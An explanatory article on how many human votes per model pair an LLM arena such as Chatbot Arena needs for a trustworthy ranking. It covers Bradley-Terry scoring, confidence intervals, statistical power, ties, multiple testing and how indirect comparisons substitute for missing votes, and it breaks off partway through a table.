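# How many human votes per model pair an LLM arena needs before its ranking can be trusted

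## How arenas collect votes, and how unevenly they fall on model pairs

A large language model (LLM) arena is a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. The largest public one, Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023. It was called Chatbot Arena until 2025 and then LMArena. AI companies regularly cite its leaderboard when they release a model.

An LLM arena ranks models using votes that compare two models at a time, and these votes are spread very unevenly across pairs. Some pairs have thousands of votes, many have a handful, and a large share have none. How far a reader should trust the ranking depends on how many votes a comparison needs and how well results against other models can substitute for missing votes.

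### Blind votes and win rates

On Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side without their names. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To keep the votes blind, Arena filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer. A vote is one judgement on one prompt or conversation; papers also call it a battle, an annotation or a label.

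The win rate of model A against model B is the share of the votes between them that A wins, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If A wins 50 of 100 votes, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 60%. Ties are common enough for this rule to matter. They made up 20.4% of Arena's votes in the September 2024 data used in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), and 30 to 40% in the three smaller Arena datasets used in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025).

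The win rates form a square table with a row and a column for each model. Each cell is calculated from the votes on one pair, and the number of those votes is its pair count. A cell with a pair count of zero is blank.

### One score per model

A leaderboard needs a single column, and averaging each row of the table would be a poor way to get one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena, point out that a plain average ignores the strength of the opponents, so a model that mostly met weak ones would come out too high. Arena at first used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' scores after each game. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. This model gives each competitor one score and derives every pair's win probability from the difference between two scores. If A has score a and B has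 score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A has a 50% chance of winning when the two models' scores are equal and a 73% chance when it leads by 1. The odds that A wins are e^(a − b) to one, where a and b are the scores of A and B.

A computer finds the scores by maximum likelihood: it searches for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the fit also needs an anchor, and Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. They also count each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show its pair, a correction known as reweighting. Arena then converts the scores to a scale that looks like chess ratings:

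Arena points = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × score ≈ 1000 + 173.7 × score

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, and a 10-point lead means a win rate of about 51.4%.

In an example with three models and 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 against B, B wins 60 against C, and A wins 60 against C. Taken alone, a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to one and a gap of ln 1.5 = 0.405, or 70 points. But a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit all three results exactly. If A were 70 points above B and B 70 above C, A would be 140 points above C and should win 69% of their votes, but it won only 60%. Fitting the model to all the votes gives A 1047 points, B 1000 and C 953. These scores imply a win rate of 56.7% for A over B and for B over C, and of 63.3% for A over C. All three rates differ from the actual votes, but the scores correctly predict each model's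 total wins, which are 120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C. A's score thus depends partly on the votes between B and C.

That dependence lets an arena rank models that have never been compared directly. It works along the comparison graph, in which each model is a node and a link joins every pair with at least one vote. Singh and colleagues restate the condition for unique and finite scores, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Ford. However the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If there are no votes between the groups, the distance between them can't be determined. If one group has won every vote between them, the best-fitting distance is infinite.

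### How many votes each pair has

K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena had 243,329 votes on 50 models in January 2024. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 200 votes. Arena was receiving 1,000 to 2,000 new votes a day, or roughly one per pair each day.

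LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) reports over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by 27 May 2025. Votes had grown twelvefold but possible pairs had grown sixty-five-fold, so the average had fallen to about 38 votes per pair. The policy's successor, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in October 2026, contains no newer total.

The average number of votes per pair depends on which models one counts. Singh and colleagues found 243 public models on the leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. Those models form 29,403 pairs, so 3 million votes would average about 100 per pair. The actual average is lower because some of the votes went to unreleased models under test.

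Outside researchers mostly work from the smaller files that Arena has released. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) analyses the earliest release in the table below, from 2023. The largest is from August 2024, and Bakshi, Bose and colleagues used it in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) to test the Bradley-Terry model. The most studied recent release, usually known as the 140K release, holds about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025, by the count in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). The remaining three are the releases used in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, two of which cover search assistants and models that read images.

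| Data | Votes | Models | Possible pairs | Votes per pair if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, 2023 | 32,980 | 20 | 190 | 174 |
| All Arena votes, January 2024 | 243,329 | 50 | 1,225 | 199 |
| Public release, June to August 2024 | 106,000 | 55 | 1,485 | 71 |
| Public vote file, August 2024 | 1,800,000 | 129 | 8,256 | 218 |
| 140K release, April to July 2025 | 136,000 | 53 | 1,378 | 99 |
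| All Arena votes, May 2025 | 3,000,000 | 400 | 79,800 | 38 |
| Search assistants | 24,000 | 13 | 78 | 308 |
| Models that read images | 30,000 | 17 | 136 | 221 |

In practice, votes concentrate on some pairs, so real arenas don't have the even spread described in the last column. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* uses September 2024 data covering 129 models and 1,374,996 votes. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had any votes, leaving 58% with none. A typical model had faced about 54 of its 128 possible opponents. Pairs with votes averaged close to 400 each, compared with 167 if the votes had been spread evenly over all possible pairs.

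In the 140K release, fewer pairs have no votes, but many have only a few. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) reports votes on more than 1,200 pairs, close to nine in ten of those possible, including every pair within a group of 46 models. For tests of single pairs, however, the researchers wanted at least 200 votes per pair, and few pairs had that many. The accuracies and standard errors they report are consistent with 205 trials, which at five runs per pair means 41 pairs, or about 3% of those with any votes.

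Other users of the same release had the same problem and dropped models until the remaining pairs had enough votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* kept 23 of the 53 models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) kept only the five with the most data, among them Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Those five make ten pairs with 3,325 votes in total, or about 330 per pair, which is more than three times the average for the release.

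Votes can be spread evenly across model pairs if someone designs the collection or selects the votes for that purpose. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also used Preference Proxy Evaluations, a set of 16,000 Arena votes on about 20 models. Its votes are spread evenly, at about 78 per pair, but no pair has as many as 100.

### Why the counts are so uneven

A pair can gain votes only while both of its models are on the site. Developers release new models every few weeks and Arena retires old ones, so most pairs of models it has ranked were never online together. For their audit, Singh and colleagues ran a script from January to March 2025 that took part in battles and recorded which models appeared. The script found about 60 public models on the text leaderboard, which form some 1,770 pairs. That is roughly 6% of the pairs that all 243 public models could form. The other 94% gained few or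 no votes in those months.

The operator decides how often each online model appears. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they deliberately showed pairs of similar strength more often, because those are the hardest to separate, and they proposed a rule for choosing pairs based on the votes already received. LMArena's May 2025 policy used fixed weights. A new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, and its weight dropped to 1 after release. The ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3 because, according to LMArena, visitors would rather see good answers than bad ones.

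Differences in weight between models produce much larger differences in votes between pairs, because a pair's chance of being drawn depends on the weights of both models. Suppose that 60 models are online: five new models with a weight of 5 each, the top ten with a weight of 3 each, and 45 ordinary models with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 100. If the site draws the two models in each battle independently according to these weights, then out of 10,000 votes, a pair of new models would get about 50, a pair from the top ten about 18, and a pair of ordinary models about 2. With equal weights, every pair would get between five and six.

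The weights suit a site whose priority is to rank new models quickly and whose visitors mostly care about the top models, but they leave few votes for models in the middle and bottom of the table. A new model is also sampled most heavily in the weeks after its release, against whichever models are online then, so its vote counts against older models depend on when it was released.

A retired model keeps its votes but collects no new ones, so any of its pairs with few votes stay that way. Under the May 2025 policy, LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models in the same series had appeared, or if more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less.

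Some votes also go to unreleased models. Developers test models on Arena under code names before release, and a vote between a public model and an unreleased one adds nothing to the table of public pairs unless the unreleased model later appears on it. Singh and colleagues' script found 64 such models from ten providers in the first three months of 2025, 27 of them from Meta on the text leaderboard alone. They note that these models also counted as new and so got the high weight.

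In some arenas, visitors add to the skew by choosing which models to compare. Compar:IA, which the French government runs, lets people pick the two models or ask for a large one against a small one. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), 72% of its decisive votes (those that are not ties) come from random pairs, 19% from pairs the user chose, and 8% from the mode that sets large models against small ones. Pairs that people like to choose will collect votes regardless of how many they need.

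### The dispute over unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues argued that the uneven exposure favoured large companies. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they say the study began when one of those models seemed to appear less often than it should. Their script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It began each battle by asking the models who they were, which makes Arena discard the vote, so the audit did not affect the leaderboard.

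*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the highest share of a day's battles that included any one model from each provider. This peak was 34% each for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small developer. Over the longer run, the paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, and that these two, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%.

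The daily figures are rough estimates. OpenAI's 34% is 34 appearances in 100 sampled battles, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Reka's 3.3% is 5 appearances in 151. Each figure is also the maximum over all of a provider's models and days, so a company with fifteen models in the sample has many more chances of an extreme day than a company with one. Still, noise of this size cannot explain the gap between 3% and 34%.

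The detailed counts suggest that the gap is larger between kinds of model than between companies. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model code-named "enigma" took part in 52 of 152 sampled battles, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash took part in 8. A high weight for newcomers would contribute to this difference, but the weights of May 2025, if they already applied, would not produce one this large. In the example with 60 models, a newcomer takes part in about 10% of battles. A model with a weight of 5 would reach enigma's share of about a third only if the weights of all models online added up to about 30.

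The audit's evidence on retirement is stronger, because it draws on Arena's own published battle counts. Of the 243 public models, 205 took part in ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025 and were in effect retired, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The two numbers add up to more than 243, so the lists must overlap or cover different periods. Some 87.8% of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had been retired either officially or in effect, against 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is smaller than the headline number suggests. More than four in five models on the board had almost stopped collecting votes, which matters more for pair counts.

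In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena did not deny that its sampling is unequal. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. That is close to the audit's combined figure of 38.6%, made up of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly, and a public list followed in June 2025.

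Arena no longer uses the fixed weights. Under the policy in force in October 2026, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" that Arena does not specify. Uniform sampling evens out the votes across pairs of models that are online for the same length of time. It cannot supply the missing votes between models from different years, and it does not sample a pair more often when that pair is short of votes.

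The same policy requires at least 20% of battles to be between two public models, although every battle includes at least one. With 60 public models online, 10,000 votes would guarantee only about 2,000 between public models, or roughly one per pair. The actual share may be much higher.

### Splitting by language and subject

Arena publishes separate leaderboards for several languages and for subjects such as coding and mathematics, and each needs its own table of pairs. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% in Chinese and less than 2% in any other language. At those shares, an average pair with about 200 votes would have about 150 in English, 10 in Chinese and fewer than 4 each in Russian, German and French.

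Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that Russian alone had reached 15.7% in December 2024. The number of possible model pairs grew faster. At the May 2025 average of 38 votes per pair, a 15.7% share would be about six votes on Russian prompts.

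## How many votes a single pair needs

Suppose A and B are the only two models on the site and n people have voted between them. A's share of the votes estimates its true win rate, the rate it would reach over an unlimited number of similar voters and prompts. Votes on other models can make this estimate more precise, but only under assumptions covered in the next section. The counts in this section don't rely on such votes.

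### The margin on a win rate

If every vote is an independent win or loss, A's wins behave like heads from a biased coin. A single vote, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is A's true win rate. The average of n votes therefore has a typical error, or standard error, of

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the observed win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Since p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the models are equal, the margin for a closely matched pair is

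95% margin = 1.96 × 0.5 / √n = 0.98 / √n

When two models are evenly matched, the 95% margin of error on their win rate is 14 percentage points at 50 votes, 10 at 100, 7 at 200 and 3 at 1,000. At 38 votes, the average for an Arena pair in May 2025, it is 16 points. If two models split 100 votes evenly, either could still be ahead by up to about 70 Arena points.

Since p is unknown, the simplest interval, the Wald interval, uses the observed win rate instead. This works badly with few votes. If A wins 9 votes out of 10, the interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. If A wins three out of three, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out this second fault in tests of AI agents.

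The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true win rate under which the observed result would be unsurprising. With z = 1.96 and an observed win rate of p̂, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains the centre of the range as the win rate after adding about four imaginary votes, half wins and half losses. These pull extreme results towards 50% and have less effect as real votes accumulate. Nine wins out of ten give a range of 60% to 98%. Three out of three give a range of 44% to 100%, so three straight wins don't establish that A is better.

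*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) compared the Wald and Wilson intervals on samples of 20. Averaged over all possible true proportions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the truth 85.1% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.3%. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends the Wilson interval for win rates for this reason. The choice matters for lopsided pairs and for pairs with few votes. It makes little difference for a close pair with a moderate number of votes. At 25 wins in 50, the Wald margin is 13.9 percentage points and the Wilson margin is 13.4.

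### Votes needed to detect a lead

An analyst detects a lead when the 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. Power is the chance of detecting a real lead, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

For the interval to clear 50%, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. Observed win rates scatter around the true rate p, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below p. So p must lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above 50%:

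p − 0.5 = 2.80 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

For 90% power, the constant is 10.5 instead of 7.85. The last column of the table applies to testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 models at once, as explained below.

| True win rate | Lead in Arena points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power | 80% power, all pairs of 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
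| 75% | 191 | 24 | 32 | 73 |
| 70% | 147 | 41 | 55 | 130 |
| 65% | 108 | 79 | 106 | 250 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 250 | 590 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,040 | 2,400 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 | 15,300 |
| 51.4% | 10 | 9,500 | 12,700 | 29,500 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 | 61,100 |

These counts assume the analyst checks the result only once, after collecting the planned number of votes. Checking as votes arrive requires different tests. The counts are also slightly too low for lopsided pairs. For example, at a 70% win rate, a more careful calculation gives 47 votes instead of 41.

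Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a simpler version of the formula above that fixes p(1 − p) at 0.25 and aims for 90% power, which gives n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)². At a 56% win rate, this requires about 731 votes. At 65%, Lee's version gives 117 votes, while the formula above gives 106. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, calculates 114 for the same win rate and power.

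Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed, as the rows for 60% and 55% show, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. A 70-point lead on Arena takes 190 votes, while a 10-point lead takes 9,500, or 50 times as many. In January 2024, an average Arena pair gained roughly one vote a day. At that rate, it would have needed half a year to collect 190 votes and 26 years to collect 9,500.

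### How close real pairs are

Lee examined 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the votes, so 26 votes would have been enough to detect the difference with 90% power. But six of the 34 pairs were within 10 percentage points of even, and the median pair among those six needed about 500 votes for the same power. The sample is small, and Lee notes that pairs with clear differences tended to get more votes, so close pairs may be more common than six in 34.

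Close pairs were more common on BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them. There, 27 of 66 pairs were within 10 percentage points of even. The median gap among those 27 was 4.9 percentage points, which takes about 1,100 votes to detect by Lee's formula. These gaps are rough estimates because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes.

Few pairs in the recent public data have enough votes to settle a close contest. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) started from Arena's 140K release, kept decisive first votes on single-turn conversations of moderate length, and then selected nine models with many votes. The 33 pairs it used had 111 to 183 votes each, enough to detect a win rate of 60 to 63% with 80% power. Restricting the data to English would have left only three pairs with 100 votes or more, so the researchers dropped that restriction.

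Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, putting the observed gap into the formula and deciding whether the full comparison is affordable. In the worked example, a pilot with a 56% win rate after 50 votes leads to the figure of 731. But 50 votes leave a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the true win rate could plausibly be 70%, which needs 55 votes, or 50%, where there is no lead to find. A pilot this small can identify a lopsided pair, but it can't establish how many votes a close one needs. It is safer to decide in advance how large a lead would matter and look up that row.

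### Naming the better model and measuring its lead

Someone who only has to choose between two models can pick the one with more votes. That choice is right 95% of the time when the better model's true win rate is 1.64 standard errors above 50%. Reaching that level takes about a third of the votes in the 80% column: 65 at a 60% win rate, 270 at 55%, and 3,300 for a lead of 10 Arena points. Being right 80% of the time takes 17, 70 and about 850 votes, respectively.

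Fewer votes are enough if the leading model doesn't have to be proven better. After 1,000 votes on a pair separated by 10 Arena points, the better model is ahead about 82% of the time, but the 95% interval for its win rate excludes 50% only about 15% of the time. A reader who sees the result therefore usually can't tell whether the lead is due to chance. That may not matter when choosing between two similarly priced models, since the worse one is nearly as good. A published claim that one model beats another needs the larger count.

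*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) distinguishes two measures for tests of models that play games. "Decision accuracy" is the share of model pairs for which a small batch of games gives the same winner as a large one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest gap that a given number of games can reliably reveal. The paper describes the minimum detectable effect as more practical because it needs no large reference batch.

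Measuring the size of a lead can take hundreds of votes even when the lead is obvious. At a 90% win rate, a dozen votes usually show which model is better, but estimating the rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 380. Near 50%, the same precision takes about 1,070 votes, and reducing the margin of error to 1 percentage point takes 9,600.

### Ties

A tie does not show which model is better. The simplest way to allow for ties is to treat the vote counts in the table as decisive votes and divide them by the share of all votes that are decisive. The win rate must also be calculated from decisive votes alone. If A wins 55% of decisive votes, the pair needs 780 decisive votes. If 20% of all votes are ties, that requires 780 / 0.8, or about 970 votes in total. With 35% ties, it requires about 1,200.

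Counting each tie as half a win gives the same answer if the formula uses the correct variance. In the example with 20% ties, A's win rate drops from 55% to 54%, and the table's formula would give 1,220 votes. That is too many, because a vote scored as one half varies less than a vote scored as 0 or 1. If t is the share of ties, the variance of a vote is p(1 − p) − t/4, which lowers the requirement to about 970 votes. Arena points count ties as half wins, so at a 20% tie rate a 10-point lead requires about 7,600 votes, compared with 9,500 with no ties.

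Ties are most common between closely matched models, where decisive votes are most needed. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled Arena pairs, but 21.1% among those within 10 percentage points of even. A tie is therefore weak evidence that two models are close, and some ranking methods use that evidence. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below a threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that a single threshold for all pairs fitted Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%.

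An organiser who controls the prompts can avoid some ties. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' answers differed, using the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. The top fifth of prompts produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection. Cutting a 30% tie rate by that much would reduce the votes needed by about a fifth, if the decisive votes still split between the models in the same proportion. But the resulting win rate would describe only prompts on which the models differ, and a public arena can't choose its visitors' prompts.

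Lee also tested whether first screening types of prompt and then concentrating votes on those with the clearest preferences increases statistical power. In a replay of Arena votes grouped by features such as language, this did not improve power on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with several human judgements each, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

### Testing many pairs at once

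The 95% standard allows a false lead in one test out of 20. If 50 models were all equally good, testing each of their 1,225 pairs would produce about 61 false leads. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The error rate for each pair becomes 5% / 1,225, or about 0.004%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.10. The multiplier in the formula becomes (4.10 + 0.84)², or about 24.4, so every pair needs 3.1 times as many votes, and detecting a 60% win rate takes 590 votes instead of 190.

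The number of votes needed per pair grows slowly with the number of models. With 400 models, there are 79,800 pairs, and each needs 4.3 times as many votes as a single test would. A developer who compares one model with 49 other models runs 49 tests, and each pair needs 2.2 times as many votes as a single test would. Someone who picked a single pair before seeing any results doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

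Bonferroni is stricter than many readers need because it limits the chance of even one false lead anywhere in the table. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers two alternatives. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but applies the full Bonferroni threshold only to the strongest result, then relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false leads among reported leads. If about half of the 1,225 pairs show a detectable lead, its threshold is about 2.5% per pair, and the number of votes needed rises by only about 20%. This standard is reasonable for a leaderboard because its readers can tolerate a few wrong orderings among hundreds of right ones.

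### Several votes on one prompt or from one person

The formulas count independent votes. Ten people who judge the same two answers to the same prompt mostly react to the same strengths and mistakes, so together they supply less information than ten people with ten prompts. If m votes share a prompt and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then n votes are worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

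Agreement between judges gives a rough estimate of ρ. When neither model is better overall and there are no ties, the correlation between two judges' votes is 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of the time they agree. Boubdir and colleagues report about 70% agreement between their annotators, which implies a ρ of 0.4. Ten votes on one prompt are then equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more votes on that prompt can't raise this above 2.5. In *BrowserArena* (2025), an arena for agents that browse the web, annotators agreed only 57.6% of the time. That implies a ρ of about 0.15, so ten votes on one prompt are equivalent to about four independent votes.

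*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by giving every prompt its own preference rate. It compares two OpenAI models on 80 MT-Bench prompts, generating repeated answers to each. More answers per prompt make the estimates of those 80 rates more precise, but they don't show how the models would do on other prompts. At a ρ of 0.4, votes on 80 prompts, however many, could never give more information than 200 independent votes.

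Ignoring such grouping can make a result look far more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated standard errors on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for correlation within passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. Offsetting this roughly threefold increase by adding similar passages would take about nine times as many questions.

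Repeated prompts are not a practical problem on Arena. Lee found that more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair, and that allowing for repeats left the standard errors unchanged. Lee grouped votes by prompt rather than by person, so this result does not cover repeat voters. A visitor who always prefers longer answers, for example, will tend to favour the same model each time a pair comes up. Repeat voters should still have little effect on a single pair in a large public arena, because with 60 models online and even sampling, someone who votes 50 times would see fewer than one repeated pair on average.

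Correlation between votes from the same annotator matters more in paid studies with few annotators. If 50 people each cast ten votes on one pair and this correlation, ρ, is 0.1, their 500 votes are worth about 260 independent ones. The usual remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, which allows votes within a group, such as those from one annotator, to be correlated. *CoArena* (2026), an arena for agents that operate computers, uses it. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that these errors are too small when there are few groups. Anglin's simulations suggest also replacing 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, with a larger one that depends on the number of groups. With five annotators it would be about 2.8, however many votes each casts.

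### Round-number advice

A rule of thumb such as "500 to 1,000 battles per pair" suits only one range of leads in the table. With 80% power, 500 votes can detect a win rate of 56.2%, a lead of about 43 Arena points, and 1,000 votes can detect 54.4%, or about 31 points. The rule gives far more votes than necessary for a pair with a 70% win rate, which needs about 40, and too few by a factor of ten or more for a 10-point lead. With a Bonferroni correction for testing all pairs of 50 models, 1,000 votes can detect only leads of about 54 points or more.

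Detecting a 53% win rate, 3 percentage points above even, takes about 2,200 votes. In Miller's example, 969 benchmark questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models' scores. But that calculation assumes that the difference on each question has a variance of 1/9, whereas a vote between close models has a variance of about 1/4. Miller's advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions comes from this example, so it does not carry over to votes.

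Small arenas often have far fewer votes than any of these figures. The *BrowserArena* leaderboard is based on 109 battles, and even if all of them had involved the same two agents, the margin of error would have been 9 percentage points. Large arenas have more votes but also far more pairs. Giving 1,000 votes to every pair of 50 models would take 1.2 million votes. For the 400 models that Arena had ranked by May 2025, it would take 80 million, but Arena had collected only about 3 million.

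## How results against other models make up for missing votes

Few pairs in a large arena have the hundreds or thousands of direct votes needed to rank two closely matched models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, many pairs need far fewer, because each LLM has a single score. Votes between A and C give an estimate of the difference in their scores, and votes between B and C do the same for that pair. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the difference between A and B. This works only if a single score per LLM describes fairly well how people vote.

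### What a pair's votes reveal about a score difference

To convert the standard error of a win rate, √(p(1 − p) / n), into an error in scores, divide it by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is the rate at which the win rate rises as the lead grows. That slope is also p(1 − p), so

standard error of the score difference = 1 / √(n p(1 − p))

Statisticians call n p(1 − p) the information in the pair's votes. In an evenly matched pair, each vote adds 0.25, so a hundred votes add 25. That gives a standard error of 0.2, or 35 Arena points.

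A vote adds only 0.09 units of information about the gap between two models if one wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 if it wins 99%, so large leads are hard to measure. A 600-point lead means a win rate of 97% and an 800-point lead means 99%, and a few dozen votes are too few to distinguish the two.

### Votes as an electrical network

The precision of a comparison that uses all the votes can be calculated like the resistance of an electrical circuit. Each model is a junction, and each pair with votes is a wire with conductance n p(1 − p), where n is the pair's number of votes and p is the probability that one model beats the other. The wire's resistance is 1 divided by its conductance, and it equals the variance of the score difference estimated from that pair's votes alone. Resistances add along a route, and conductances add across parallel routes.

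The effective resistance between two models is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between them. It equals the variance of their estimated score difference when the estimate uses all the votes. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that, in a sufficiently well-connected network, the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with this variance as the number of models grows.

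Suppose that models A, B and C are equally strong. A and B have only 20 head-to-head votes, but each has 1,000 votes against C.

| Votes used | Conductance | Resistance | Standard error in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 direct votes | 5 | 0.2 | 78 |
| 2,000 votes against C | 125 | 0.008 | 15.5 |
| All votes | 130 | 0.0077 | 15.2 |

Each wire to C has a conductance of 250 and a resistance of 0.004. The route through C uses both wires, so its resistance is 0.008. The 2,000 votes against C are as informative about A and B as 500 direct votes, a ratio of four to one. All the votes together are as informative as 520 direct votes.

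The direct votes supply only 5/130, or about 4%, of the information. If B had won 12 of the 20, those votes alone would put B 70 points ahead. But if the results against C put A 10 points ahead, the combined estimate would still put A about 7 points ahead.

Votes against C count for less if C is much weaker or stronger than A and B. If both beat C 90% of the time, the 2,000 votes count as only 180 direct votes, and the standard error from all votes is 25 points. If both beat C 99% of the time, the 2,000 votes count as 20 direct votes, and the standard error is 55 points.

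If the Bradley-Terry model holds, extra votes on any pair never make any comparison less precise. This follows from Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which states that raising the conductance of any wire never increases the resistance between two junctions.

### Why votes per model matter more than votes per pair

If N votes are spread evenly over all pairs of K equally strong models, the arena can estimate the gap between any two models as precisely as it could from N / (K − 1) direct votes between them. In January 2024, Arena had 50 models and an average of 199 votes per pair. With an even spread, each estimate would have been as precise as one from about 4,970 direct votes. Its standard error would have been 5 points, compared with 25 using only the pair's own votes. That is enough to detect a 14-point lead with 80% power. The pair's own votes would have supplied 2/K, or 4%, of the information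 about the gap, and votes involving other models would have supplied the rest.

By May 2025, the average had fallen to 38 votes per pair, a fifth of the earlier figure, but N / (K − 1) had risen to about 7,500. If the votes had been spread evenly, the typical comparison would therefore have been more precise than before. The actual precision was lower on both dates because the votes were spread unevenly and the models differed in strength.

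For uneven votes, a simple approximation uses only the number of votes that each model has received. Han and colleagues prove a version of it for graphs in which each pair meets at most once. Where the graph has no bottleneck and the models are close in strength, the difference between models with n_A and n_B votes has

standard error in Arena points ≈ 347 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) used Arena data with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. By this formula, a comparison between the models with the fewest and most votes would have a standard error of 11 points. For two models with 954 votes each, the standard error would be 16 points, whether or not voters had ever compared them directly. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a similar shortcut on Arena data.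 It adds up n p(1 − p) over all of a model's opponents and treats 1 divided by the total as the variance of the model's score.

A direct test of this theory would hide all the votes on some pairs, fit the scores to the rest and predict the hidden votes. Daynauth and colleagues ran a looser test that hid a random quarter of all votes. On Arena's uneven data, the Bradley-Terry predictions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.82, against 0.90 for Elo ratings. On a smaller dataset in which 11 models had 501 to 529 votes each, both methods scored 0.87. But hiding votes at random leaves most pairs with direct votes in the fitted data, so the test is better evidence of how well a single score fits the votes than of how well other votes replace missing ones.

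### Chains, stars and dense graphs

The same number of votes can give very different precision depending on which pairs of models they compare. The table shows four ways to spread 245,000 votes over 50 equally strong models. In the star, every other model is compared only with a single reference model. In the chain, each model is compared only with the ones next to it. In the last design, the models are split into two groups of 25, with votes on every pair within each group but on only one pair across the groups.

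| Design | Pairs with votes | Votes on each | Smallest standard error (points) | Largest standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,225 | 200 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Star | 49 | 5,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
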